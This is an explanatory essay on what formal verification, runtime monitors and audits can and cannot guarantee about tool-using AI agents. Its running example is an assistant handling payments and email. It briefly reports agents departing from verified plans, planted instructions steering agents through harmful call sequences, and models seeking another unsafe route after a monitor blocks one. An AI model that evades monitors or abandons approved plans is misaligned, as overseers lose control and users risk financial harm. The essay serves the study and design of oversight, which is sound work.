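# Limits of formal verification for autonomous AI systems: which properties can be stated precisely and enforced from outside

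## What formal verification proves about an agent

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Hardware designers routinely use it on integrated circuits, and over the last few decades researchers have extended it to large pieces of software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. These proofs are often far too long for a person to check reliably, so a computer program usually checks each step.

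Formal verification has recently been applied to *agents*, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through tools over many steps. An agent reads a request, calls a tool such as a bank's interface or a calendar, reads the result and picks the next call. Some calls have irreversible effects, and a written instruction to behave well does not ensure that the model will. This has led to interest in proof and in programs outside the agent that check what it does.

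### An assistant with seven requirements

Consider an assistant that can read its user's calendar, send email and transfer money. Seven requirements apply to it:

1. Transfers to any one recipient total at most 1,000 a day.
2. After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing more.
3. No transfer above 500 goes out without prior human approval.
4. No email containing personal data goes to an unapproved recipient.
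5. A confirmation eventually follows every payment.
6. The meeting slots that the assistant offers do not depend on why other slots are taken.
7. The assistant acts in the user's interest.

The assistant is a hypothetical example based mostly on two papers. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an email and payments assistant under rules close to requirements 1, 2 and 4, and discusses the rule about confirmations separately. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may disclose when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy slots influence what it offers. The approval rule is a common business control, and requirement 7 is probably the one most users would name first.

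Each item on the list can be judged by whether the requirement can be stated exactly enough for a fixed procedure to determine if a given run met it, and by whether something outside the agent can enforce it whatever the language model proposes. An outside program may be unable to enforce a requirement that is stated exactly, or may strictly enforce a rule that covers only part of what the user meant.

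### Actions, traces and rules

An *action* is one tool call with its arguments, such as a transfer of 600 to Ana. Ray represents it as a pair consisting of a type (such as transfer or send email) and the data that go with it. There are only a few types, but the data may have no limit, so the set of possible actions can be infinite. A rule therefore has to describe the permitted actions rather than list them all.

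A *trace* is the sequence of actions and results in one run of the agent. A *property* is a condition that each trace either meets or breaks; mathematically, it is the set of traces that meet it. Suppose that in one day the assistant transfers 600 to Ana, then 700 to Ben, then 500 to Ana. Each transfer is under 1,000, but the trace breaks requirement 1 at the third action, when Ana's total reaches 1,100. A system *has* a property if every trace it can produce meets it.

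A *specification* is a requirement written in a formal language, so that a program can check it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, built a system for agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings, and one of their specifications covers the rule that an agent must check that no flight on a reservation has already flown before it cancels the reservation:

∀ *c* : Cancel. ∃ *c′* : No-Flown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.id = *c*.id ∧ *c′*.result = true

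The formula means that for every cancellation *c* in the trace, an earlier flown-status check *c′* on the same reservation returned "true", meaning that no flight has flown. The parts joined by ∧ are *predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions inside a rule. Someone must supply a way to decide whether each predicate holds, and here the recorded arguments and results are enough.

A *monitor* is a program that observes the agent's actions and may also be able to refuse them. A *policy* is the set of rules that a monitor enforces. Ray uses "policy" to mean the set of acceptable traces, which is equivalent once the rules are fixed.

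### What a proof relates

A proof about a system relates three things: a *model*, which is a mathematical description of what the system does; *assumptions* about its environment, meaning everything it interacts with; and a specification. The theorem has the form "in every environment that meets the assumptions, every trace that the model can produce satisfies the specification". This is a strong statement because it covers even traces that nobody has imagined. How far it applies in practice depends entirely on how well the model matches the actual software, the assumptions match the real environment, and the specification matches what the user wants.

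A program between the assistant and the bank can limit transfers to 1,000 per recipient per day. For each recipient and day, it keeps a total, *spent*, which starts at zero. When the assistant requests a transfer of *v*, the program checks whether *spent* + *v* ≤ 1,000. If so, it adds *v* to the total and forwards the transfer; otherwise it refuses. Ray uses the same kind of counter for the daily cap and takes the day from a trusted clock. The total starts below the limit and no step can take it over, so by induction it never exceeds 1,000.

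Now suppose the model is wrong. The proof treats the test and the update as a single step, but the real program handles two requests at the same time. Ana's total is 600 when two requests for 300 arrive together. The program checks each request against the total of 600, gets 900, and lets both through, so Ana has now received 1,200 in all.

The model could also be right but an assumption false. The proof assumes that each forwarded transfer reaches the bank only once. If the network delivers a transfer of 600 twice, Ana again receives 1,200 while the counter shows 600.

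The specification can be wrong even when everything else is sound. Here it defines a recipient as an account number, but Ana has two accounts, so she can receive 2,000 a day even though the theorem is true. The induction is correct in all of these cases, and a better proof-checker would not have helped.

Real verified software has failed in much the same ways. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several servers cooperate to keep data consistent. All three had machine-checked proofs, but code review and testing found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network,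 but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can duplicate packets. A duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data, so a client could see the reply to a message without the message. Verdi's server treated each network read as a whole request and crashed when it received only part of one. IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system would execute a request exactly once. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the paper, lists specifications that promise "too little or too much" among the ways a verified system can still have bugs.

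The three tool bugs point to a further dependence, on the checker itself: two of them could lead IronFleet's framework to accept incorrect programs.

The same study is also good evidence that proofs work. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately searched for errors in the verified protocols as part of more than eight months of work and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol errors. They acknowledge that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if proofs prevent errors in the code they cover and the remaining bugs occur in the components around it, which typically ran to a few hundred lines.

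The system by He et al. has the same three parts, adapted to agents. Before the agent acts, it must write a plan as a graph whose steps are tool calls, with conditions that decide which branch to take. This plan is the model in the proof. The assumptions are *contracts* for the tools, each stating what must be true of a call's inputs (a payment must be positive, say) and what will be true of its result. The specifications are formulas like the one about cancellations. An automated verifier tracks what must hold at each point in the plan, given the contracts and the branches taken so far. It checks that every call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path to an end satisfies every formula. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, computes the time since booking and cancels if that is at most 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan before the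 agent has called any tool because it omits the flown-status check.

Each of the three parts needed a safeguard. An agent may depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks every call. If a tool returns something that its contract rules out, the system aborts the run because the proof no longer applies. The specifications were safeguarded only by human review. The researchers had a language model draft the formulas from the written policies and then checked them by hand, clause by clause, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. While auditing the results, they still found that some formulas misstated the policy and others were missing. Their main result was that there were no violations on 207 tasks with any of four language models. However, they counted a violation only when a contract or formula was breached, and the monitor blocks calls by testing those same contracts and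 formulas. A correctly built monitor should therefore produce zero violations whether or not the formulas express what the airline meant.

### Before, during and after the run

Proof before a run, checks during it and inspection afterwards are separate activities, though writers often use "verification" for all of them.

*Verifying* a system means proving something about it before it runs. The proof covers every run that a model of the system allows, but an accurate model is hard to build for an agent that composes its next step as it goes. *Monitoring* means checking each action while the system runs. The monitor by He and colleagues adds each proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the result would break any formula. It doesn't need a description of how the agent arrives at its proposals, but it can't check actions the agent has yet to generate. *Auditing* means checking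 the trace after the run is over. The auditor can check each action against what came before and after it, but by then it is too late to stop a transfer of money.

An experiment by He and colleagues on 50 airline tasks shows how much the first two differ in practice. They added the parts of their system one at a time. With an unverified plan, an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations and one built on Gemini 3 Flash committed 27. Verifying the plans lowered the counts only to 10 and 24, and adding a library of pre-verified sub-plans left them at 12 and 22. Adding the monitor brought both to zero. Plans that had not fully passed verification account for some of the violations that remained before the monitor was added. But in a related experiment with GPT-5.4-mini and the same library, 65 of 68 plans did pass, so the larger cause was probably that agents departed from sound plans,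 and a proof about a plan applies to an agent only while the agent follows it.

The two activities can also be combined. The program that enforced the daily cap monitors the assistant during the run, and a proof completed beforehand verifies that monitor by induction on its counter.

Research effort is uneven across the three. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and classed 15 as working before execution, 8 during it and 6 after it, with no defined moment for the rest. Most of the 15 need a finite workflow that someone has laid out in advance. The counts are rough, since the researchers repeated their search and found ten eligible studies they had missed. Of the six that work after execution, four are benchmarks and two use a language model to criticise the output. None audits recorded traces against a formal specification in the sense just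 described. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) does so, on attack traces from existing security benchmarks. Its central finding is that the usefulness of such checks depends as much on what the log contains as on the expressive power of the formal language. For example, if the log records the amount of each transfer but not the recipient, no formula will let an auditor check whether requirement 1 was met.

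*Testing* differs from all three. A tester picks some cases, runs the system on them and looks at what happens. The benchmarks in Dantas and colleagues' review are tests in this sense. A test runs the real system on a real network, so it can expose a wrong model or false assumption on which a proof would depend. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test only the parts assumed correct in the proofs, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they reported.

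Testing covers only the cases tried. If a system breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of cases, it will pass *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a clean record on 207 tasks, taken purely as a test result, is compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a violation on about 1.4 per cent of tasks. Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble future cases. That assumption is weak for an agent that reads email from strangers, because a stranger can choose what to write and will look for a case the tester left out. The proof about the daily cap does not depend on where requests come from or how the language model produces them, so a planted request for an eleventh hundred-unit transfer to the same account is refused just as an honest one would be.

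## Why proofs about the language model itself reach so little

The proof about the daily cap covers a short program between the assistant and the bank, not the language model. A proof that the model would never propose a forbidden transfer would be worth more, because the outside program would then have nothing to refuse. Researchers have produced roughly this kind of proof, but for agents built very differently from today's.

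### A decision-maker written as rules

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified the decision-making part of a search-and-rescue robot, a satellite and an unmanned aircraft. In these designs, a conventional control system handles continuous tasks such as holding a course, while a separate program makes the choices. That program stores the agent's beliefs and goals as explicit entries and applies rules to them. Under one sample rule, if an agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

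The researchers examined these programs with a *model checker*, a tool that tests every possible execution of a program against a logical formula. Wherever the next step depended on a sensor report, the tool explored what the program would do both with and without that report, so the researchers needed no theory of how the world behaves. They proved that the aircraft's agent follows several rules adapted from aviation regulations, including that whenever it believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi. For the satellite, a failed proof exposed a bug that could send it towards two positions at once.

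This worked because the choices were discrete and the inputs few. The control system reduced its measurements to yes-or-no alerts, such as whether a value had reached a threshold, so the checker could try every combination. Beliefs and goals were entries in the program, so a formula could refer to them by name. A language model takes in almost any text and computes its next action through billions of arithmetic operations, and no line of its code records whether taxi clearance has arrived.

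Even for the rule-based agents, the guarantee covered only the agents' choices. A rescue robot can miss a survivor under the rubble, conclude that the area is empty and leave, and still meet its specification. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this because, they argue, nobody can model the real world precisely. They get stronger results by adding assumptions. For example, if the sensors always detect a person, then either the robot finds a survivor or the area really is empty.

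Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, objects that such proofs verify intentions and leave out the hard part. He imagines an agent with an inner component that only labels the next action "good" or "bad". It is trivial to verify that a component always outputs "good", but the rest of the agent can still do anything. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2013 work, where the verified component does select the actions, but it fits language-model agents better. In the airline experiments by He and colleagues, agents apparently departed from written plans that had passed verification.

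### The undecidability argument

Several authors have argued that no tool could do for every agent what the model checker did for these. The argument starts from the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable in 1936: no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. A tool can easily check, for example, whether a program is under a hundred lines long.

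For any program *e* that has no access to the bank, we can build an assistant that runs *e* to the end and then transfers 5,000 to a stranger. This assistant breaks the daily cap if and only if *e* halts. An algorithm that could decide, for every assistant, whether it will ever break the cap would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a construction of this type.

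The argument applies to real agents only if they can run arbitrary programs. A language model alone cannot, because it performs a bounded computation for each piece of text it produces. Franco and Gershenson locate the difficulty in the loop between model and tools. The model calls a program, a computer runs it, and the output goes back into the model's context. With unlimited memory and time, this combination has the full power of a general-purpose computer. The requirement must also concern behaviour, and some agents must meet it while others do not, as with the daily cap. The last premise, which matters most below, is that the checker must answer correctly for *every* agent.

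Jilk gives a more abstract version of the argument. He treats an agent as a function from the history of inputs and actions to the next action, and a standard of conduct as a set of acceptable histories. He assumes that some histories are unacceptable and that an agent can always continue acceptably from an acceptable one. It follows that some policies always comply and others do not, and he then applies Rice's theorem. The proof has a small gap, because Jilk describes the compliant policy without showing that a program can compute it. The gap doesn't matter for a rule such as the daily cap, because a program that does nothing complies.

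A more serious worry about the last step is that robot programs are not the programs Rice's theorem describes, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann point out in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021). Robot programs interact with their surroundings, may never terminate, and always answer each input in finite time, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies it anyway, by treating the record of a whole interaction as the output of an ordinary program, but this does not show that agents which must always respond are as varied as programs in general.

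Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) supply the missing proof in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. Their robot sits idle and simulates a few steps of the program *e* in each operating cycle. If *e* halts, the robot starts behaving like another robot that breaks the rule. It responds promptly in every cycle, yet whether it will ever break the rule depends on whether *e* halts. If idling itself breaks the rule, they reverse the construction so that the robot behaves well at first and goes idle when *e* halts. The proof needs a mild condition on the rule, chiefly that idling first cannot make a forbidden run acceptable.

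They also argue that no interactive verifier can exist either. Such a verifier may read the robot's program and test the robot on inputs of its choice for a finite time before giving a verdict, and it need not be an algorithm. The robot can observe the verifier's progress. The argument uses a robot that follows the rule unless a verifier has finished and approved it, and breaks the rule after that. Approving this robot is a mistake because it will then break the rule, and rejecting it is a mistake because it then never will. This construction depends on the robot learning the verdict, so it doesn't rule out a verifier that keeps its result secret.

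### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every agent, but it doesn't show that a given agent is unverifiable. Jilk concedes that a person may be able to prove that a particular agent complies, such as one that outputs no actions. He expects proofs for more capable agents to take a lot of work, because each change to the code requires a new proof, and a proof about an agent that learns must cover everything it might learn from.

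A developer can also choose which agent to build. Franco and Gershenson prove that every sound certification method fails to certify some safe agent. This is a real limitation for anyone who must judge agents built elsewhere, but a developer can discard an uncertified design and try another. The verifier by He and colleagues applies this approach to plans. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen similarly call for "correctness-by-construction", in which engineers design a system together with its proof.

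They also conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", programs that keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs. This conclusion is harder to accept, because a governor only has to detect and block a forbidden action when the robot proposes one, not predict whether the robot ever will. The daily-cap program does this with one addition and one comparison. Jilk expects this kind of device to be relatively straightforward to build, and perhaps to verify, as long as the rules are computable.

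Undecidability becomes a problem again when a rule concerns what a submitted program would do. Franco and Gershenson show that no filter can block all programs that behave like a given dangerous one and no others. A filter that refuses every script blocks all the dangerous ones, but it also blocks the harmless ones. Restricting the agent to approved tools does not help if one of them is an interpreter, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives as data.

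Real agents have limits on their context, on the size of the values they store and on how long their tools may run. Franco and Gershenson prove that, under these limits, the question of whether an agent will ever make a forbidden request becomes decidable, provided a program can recognise such a request. A deterministic agent with finitely many possible contexts must eventually stop or return to an earlier context, after which it repeats itself. A checker can run the agent until then and look for forbidden requests along the way.

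Checking an agent by running it may take a very long time. If a context holds 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470,000 possible full contexts. Franco and Gershenson construct agents that pass through every possible context, so a checker that can only run such an agent has to look at all of them. Reading the agent's code does not remove the difficulty in general. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. These are worst cases, and an ordinary agent might be much easier to check. Still, the title of their paper is stronger than its results, which show that any finite agent can be checked in principle, though doing so could take a prohibitive amount of computation.

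A language model without tools has fixed weights and a maximum input length, so in principle a table could list what it computes for every input. Questions about what it computes are therefore decidable, and the only remaining obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer them.

### Proofs about a neural network

Neural-network verification applies to a single fixed network. The user supplies a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A tool then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it does not.

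A small network has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two hidden ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The units compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and the network adds the results. The claim to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verification tool works with ranges instead of single values of *x*. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove the claim, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If *x* ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

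The splitting makes verification slow because each ReLU unit is either on or off, so *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given condition is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method settles every instance in time that grows only moderately with the network's size. They verified aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each.

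Those networks are still used as a benchmark, alongside much larger ones. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an annual contest in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Seven tools completed the 2025 evaluation, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding and splitting as in the small example, but with tighter bounds and graphics processors for speed.

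One of the largest networks in the contest is vggnet16, named after an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A tool that runs out of time on a problem scores zero, so a network can be included even if the tools can't solve every problem set on it. Large open-weight language models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Size is a bigger obstacle than network type, since α,β-CROWN and another entrant, PyRAT, already support transformers, the design language models use. A third tool, NNV, includes a method that scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

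### From one output to a day's conduct

A typical property in the contest is *local robustness*, which means that changing each pixel value of a given image by at most some small ε never changes the image's label. If these tools did scale to a full language model, the corresponding result would be that small changes to the numerical encoding of a given prompt never change the assistant's next action.

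A proof of robustness would guarantee little about how the assistant handles money. Robustness means that the answer stays the same for all inputs near a verified prompt, whether or not the answer is right, so an assistant that pays every fraudulent invoice could be perfectly robust. The proof also covers the wrong inputs, because a stranger who wants to misuse the assistant will send it a new email with a new instruction, which need not be near any verified prompt.

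Proving stronger properties of a single output would not be enough either. Even if the model provably never proposed a transfer above 400, whatever its input, the assistant could still send Ana 400 three times in a day and break the 1,000 cap. The proof could require the model to take the day's earlier transfers into account, but it would then have to hold for every history that might arise. Each action also changes what the assistant reads next. A guarantee for a whole run requires a set of situations in which the model acts acceptably, and a proof that the next situation after any of them is also in the set, whatever the model does and however the world responds.

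Researchers do attempt such proofs for physical systems. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition category for verifying how systems that contain neural networks behave over time. They describe it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which checks networks without feedback from a controlled system. The 2026 edition included four tools and 12 benchmarks. These problems come with a mathematical model of how the controlled system responds to the network's output, whereas nobody has equations that predict what people will write in reply to an email.

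The three parts of a proof described earlier, a model of the system, assumptions about its environment and a specification, are thus all hard to supply for a learned system. The 2013 work could leave the environment unrestricted because its formulas were about beliefs. But if the property is that a self-driving car never collides with anything, and other drivers may do anything, a collision is always possible and no car satisfies the property. Restricting what other drivers may do makes a proof possible, but its guarantee then holds only when they behave as assumed. Proposals to prove things about real-world outcomes face this problem directly, because they depend on a mathematical model of the world.

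The network's task is also hard to specify. An emergency-braking system needs a network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, and nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Developers supply labelled examples instead, which define the right answer only for those images. The assistant has to tell its user's instructions from those a stranger has put in an email, and there is no formula for doing that over all possible strings of text. A partial remedy is to specify the whole system and leave the network's task undefined. The requirement then becomes a minimum distance from any object for the car, and a limit on the amount and recipient of each transfer for the assistant, both of which are plain fields in the tool call.

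The weights of a language model describe it completely and exactly, but the description is far too large for current tools and does not break up into parts with known functions. Developers also retrain and replace their models, and a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next. Jilk notes that a governor on the agent's output avoids this problem because it can stay the same while the code behind it changes. The governor does need new rules whenever the agent gets a new tool or sensor.

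## Which rules a monitor can enforce while the agent runs

When a monitor decides whether to refuse an action, it has a record of the run so far but no information about what the agent will propose next. It can enforce some of the assistant's requirements completely with that record, but it cannot enforce others even when their wording is exact.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned these slogans into definitions. They modelled a run as an infinite sequence of states and repeated the final state forever if the run ended. Later authors apply the same definitions to traces of actions, which may be finite or infinite:

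- *P* is a safety property if, for every trace σ that is not in *P*, there is a number *i* such that the first *i* actions of σ, followed by any continuation whatever, give a trace that is not in *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ is in *P*.

If a trace breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Requirement 1, the daily cap, is a safety property. A trace breaks it at the transfer that takes Ana's total for the day over 1,000, and even if Ana sends the money back, the assistant has still transferred too much. Requirement 2 is also a safety property, and a trace breaks it at the first message after the user revokes access.

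Requirement 5, that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, is a liveness property. It sets no deadline, so whatever the assistant has done so far, it could still send the missing confirmations. An auditor who finds an unconfirmed payment in the log during a run therefore cannot call it a violation.

"Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with how much harm a violation would cause. A ban on sending email on Tuesdays is a safety property, while a duty to call an ambulance eventually is a liveness property.

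Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let *S* contain every trace whose finite prefixes (opening stretches) can all be continued into a trace in *P*. This is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. Let *L* contain every trace except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. The traces in both *S* and *L* are then exactly those in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite trace can be continued into a trace in *L*. If a finite trace can be continued into a trace in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. If it cannot, all its continuations lie outside *S* and are therefore in *L*.

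The rule "the assistant sends nothing until the user approves, and the user does eventually approve" has a safety part, which forbids sending before approval, and a liveness part, which requires the approval to arrive. A monitor can enforce the safety part, but it cannot make the user approve.

### Why stopping a run enforces only safety properties

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way. The paper excludes tools such as compilers, which read the program's code and can work out what it might do in other runs.

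His argument starts from the fact that such a monitor observes a single run, so its decision can depend only on that run. Any policy it enforces must therefore be a condition that each run meets or breaks by itself. This already rules out requirement 6, because checking whether the offered slots depend on the reasons for busy ones requires comparing several possible runs.

The monitor also cannot allow a temporary violation that later steps could correct, because the program might stop before taking them. It must therefore prevent any trace that breaks the policy, which also prevents every continuation of that trace. So if an enforceable policy excludes a finite trace, it must also exclude all continuations of that trace.

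Finally, the monitor has to act during the run. If an infinite trace breaks the policy, the monitor must reject it after finitely many steps, so some finite prefix of the trace must already break the policy.

Together, these conditions define a safety property. Any trace that breaks the policy has a finite prefix that breaks it, and no continuation of that prefix complies. A monitor of this kind therefore can't enforce a policy that isn't a safety property, such as Requirement 5. A run with only a payment breaks that requirement, but a payment followed by a confirmation meets it. If the monitor stops the assistant before the payment, it prevents a run that might have complied. If it allows the payment, it can't produce the confirmation itself, and stopping the assistant then only ensures that none will come.

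A developer can therefore write a separate monitor for each requirement and run them together to enforce all the requirements. A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any looser one. For example, a monitor that enforces a cap of 800 also enforces a cap of 1,000, but it refuses some transfers that the looser policy allows. A monitor that refuses every action enforces every safety property that an idle assistant would satisfy, so a guarantee that nothing bad happens is of little use without some guarantee that the monitor lets good actions through.

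### The state a monitor has to keep

Schneider also described the monitor itself, which he called a *security automaton*. It has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the next states for each state and input. Each action the monitored program is about to take becomes an input. If the automaton has a transition for it, the action goes ahead and the state changes. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program.

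Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. Requirement 2 has the same structure, with revocation in place of the file read. The monitor keeps one variable, *revoked*, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the user revokes access. It allows sending only while *revoked* = 0. For example, if the assistant emails Ben before the user revokes access, the monitor forwards the email. When the user revokes access, the monitor sets *revoked* to 1. If the assistant then reads the calendar and tries to email Ana, the monitor allows the read but blocks the email.

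For requirement 1, the state is the table of running totals that the daily-cap program keeps. Schneider writes transitions as *guarded commands*, each of which pairs a condition with an update to the state. In this notation, the program's rule for a transfer of *v* to recipient *k* on day *d* is:

*spent*[*k*, *d*] + *v* ≤ 1,000 → *spent*[*k*, *d*] := *spent*[*k*, *d*] + *v*

Three requests to pay Ana on the same day give the following result:

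| Requested transfer | Total before | Total if forwarded | Decision | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | allow | 400 |
| 500 | 400 | 900 | allow | 900 |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | refuse | 900 |

The refused transfer does not count towards the total, so Ana can still receive 100 that day. A transfer of 200 to Ben would go through because he has his own entry.

A monitor that looked at one call at a time would have allowed all three. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, most of the defences supplied with such agents are rules about individual calls, but a planted instruction can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of calls that each look ordinary. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitors the most practical kind of protection but find that existing ones give guarantees only for one step or a short horizon. Schneider's result allows longer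 guarantees, because a security automaton can remember anything from the run so far. If it blocks every step that would break a safety property, the trace stays free of violations however long the run lasts.

Some recent systems track the whole run. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for agent skills, which are packaged tools with written instructions. The monitor's design explicitly follows Schneider's. The monitor records a run as a sequence of typed events and turns each decision into one query to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once.

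Schneider's monitors halt the program, whereas a monitor for an agent would usually refuse one action and let the agent continue. He argues that this option does not let monitors enforce any additional policies. However, the agent can try again after a refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe models that find another unsafe route after a monitor blocks the direct one. After the refusal in the table, the assistant might split the 200 into two transfers of 100. The monitor would allow one, bringing Ana's total to exactly 1,000, and refuse the other. Retrying cannot exceed the limit as long as the rule covers the whole trace and every way of paying Ana passes through the monitor.

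Some safety properties require an automaton with unlimited memory, although Schneider expects the policies people actually want to need only modest storage. The automaton must also recognise every action the policy covers. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, and some may be buried deep in the system. A bank transfer can carry a line of text to the recipient, so unless the definition covers transfers, the assistant could still message Ana after revocation by sending her a small sum.

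### Holding actions back and inserting others

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) compares two kinds of monitor. A *truncation automaton* either accepts an action or halts the program, as Schneider's monitors do. An *edit automaton* can also suppress an action or insert one of its own.

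A monitor is *sound* if what it lets out always meets the property, and *transparent* if it leaves runs that already comply unchanged, or changes them only in ways that don't matter. A monitor that refuses everything is often sound but almost never transparent. Under the strict version of transparency, where a compliant run must come out exactly as it went in, truncation automata (monitors that can only stop a run) provably enforce just the safety properties that the empty trace satisfies and that a program can check on any finite trace.

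Edit automata can enforce more rules because they can report an action as done while holding it back. When the assistant proposes a payment, the monitor holds it but tells the assistant that it went through. The monitor also holds the assistant's later actions until the assistant proposes the confirmation. The held actions then form a compliant sequence, and the monitor releases them in their original order. If the assistant never proposes the confirmation, the monitor never releases the payment. No payment therefore goes out without its confirmation, so the monitor has enforced a liveness property. Database transactions similarly delay the effect of changes until the transaction is complete.

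Ligatti and colleagues prove that this works for every computable *renewal property* that the empty trace satisfies. In a renewal property, an infinite trace complies if and only if infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. The monitor can then release longer and longer compliant prefixes, and in the limit it releases every compliant trace in full. Renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

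Requirement 5 is a renewal property if one confirmation can cover all the payments before it. The trace so far complies after each confirmation, and a run that meets the requirement either keeps reaching such points or eventually stops making payments. But suppose each confirmation names a single payment, and the assistant makes payments 1 and 2, confirms 1, makes payment 3, confirms 2, makes payment 4, confirms 3, and so on forever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment at least one is always unconfirmed. An edit automaton that waits for a compliant prefix would never release any of these actions. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern, with resources that a program opens and closes, to show that a rule of this kind is not a renewal property. A monitor might avoid this by releasing each payment together with its own confirmation, but that changes the order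 of events, so the monitor is transparent only if the order doesn't matter.

A monitor often can't pretend to carry out a real agent's actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't feign sending an email, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. No reply arrives unless the email is really sent. The assistant's payments raise the same problem if the confirmation must quote a reference number that the bank issues only after making the transfer. The monitor would hold the payment until it saw the confirmation, which the assistant couldn't write until the payment was made. Delay can also change what an action does, since a payment held over the weekend may arrive after its due date.

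An edit automaton can hold back an irreversible payment as easily as a reversible one. But if the rest of the run depends on the payment having happened, the monitor must let it through before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. If the run then ends without a confirmation, the monitor can reverse the payment only if the bank allows cancellations.

A developer can replace requirement 5 with a rule that is easier to enforce. In Schneider's example from online commerce, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. Similarly, after a payment, the assistant may do nothing except confirm it. This rule is a safety property, and a monitor enforces it by refusing all other actions. It does not guarantee a confirmation, because the assistant could still do nothing at all, but an assistant with other work to do must send the confirmation before it can continue.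 Alternatively, the developer can provide a single tool that makes the payment and then sends the confirmation. The tool is ordinary software, so the developer can verify in the usual way that it sends the confirmation.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

Adding a deadline turns requirement 5 into a safety property. If a confirmation must follow each payment within ten minutes, a payment still unconfirmed after ten minutes violates the requirement, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Schneider's theorem no longer rules out a monitor, but there still isn't one that can enforce the deadline, because the passing of time completes the violation and a monitor can't stop time.

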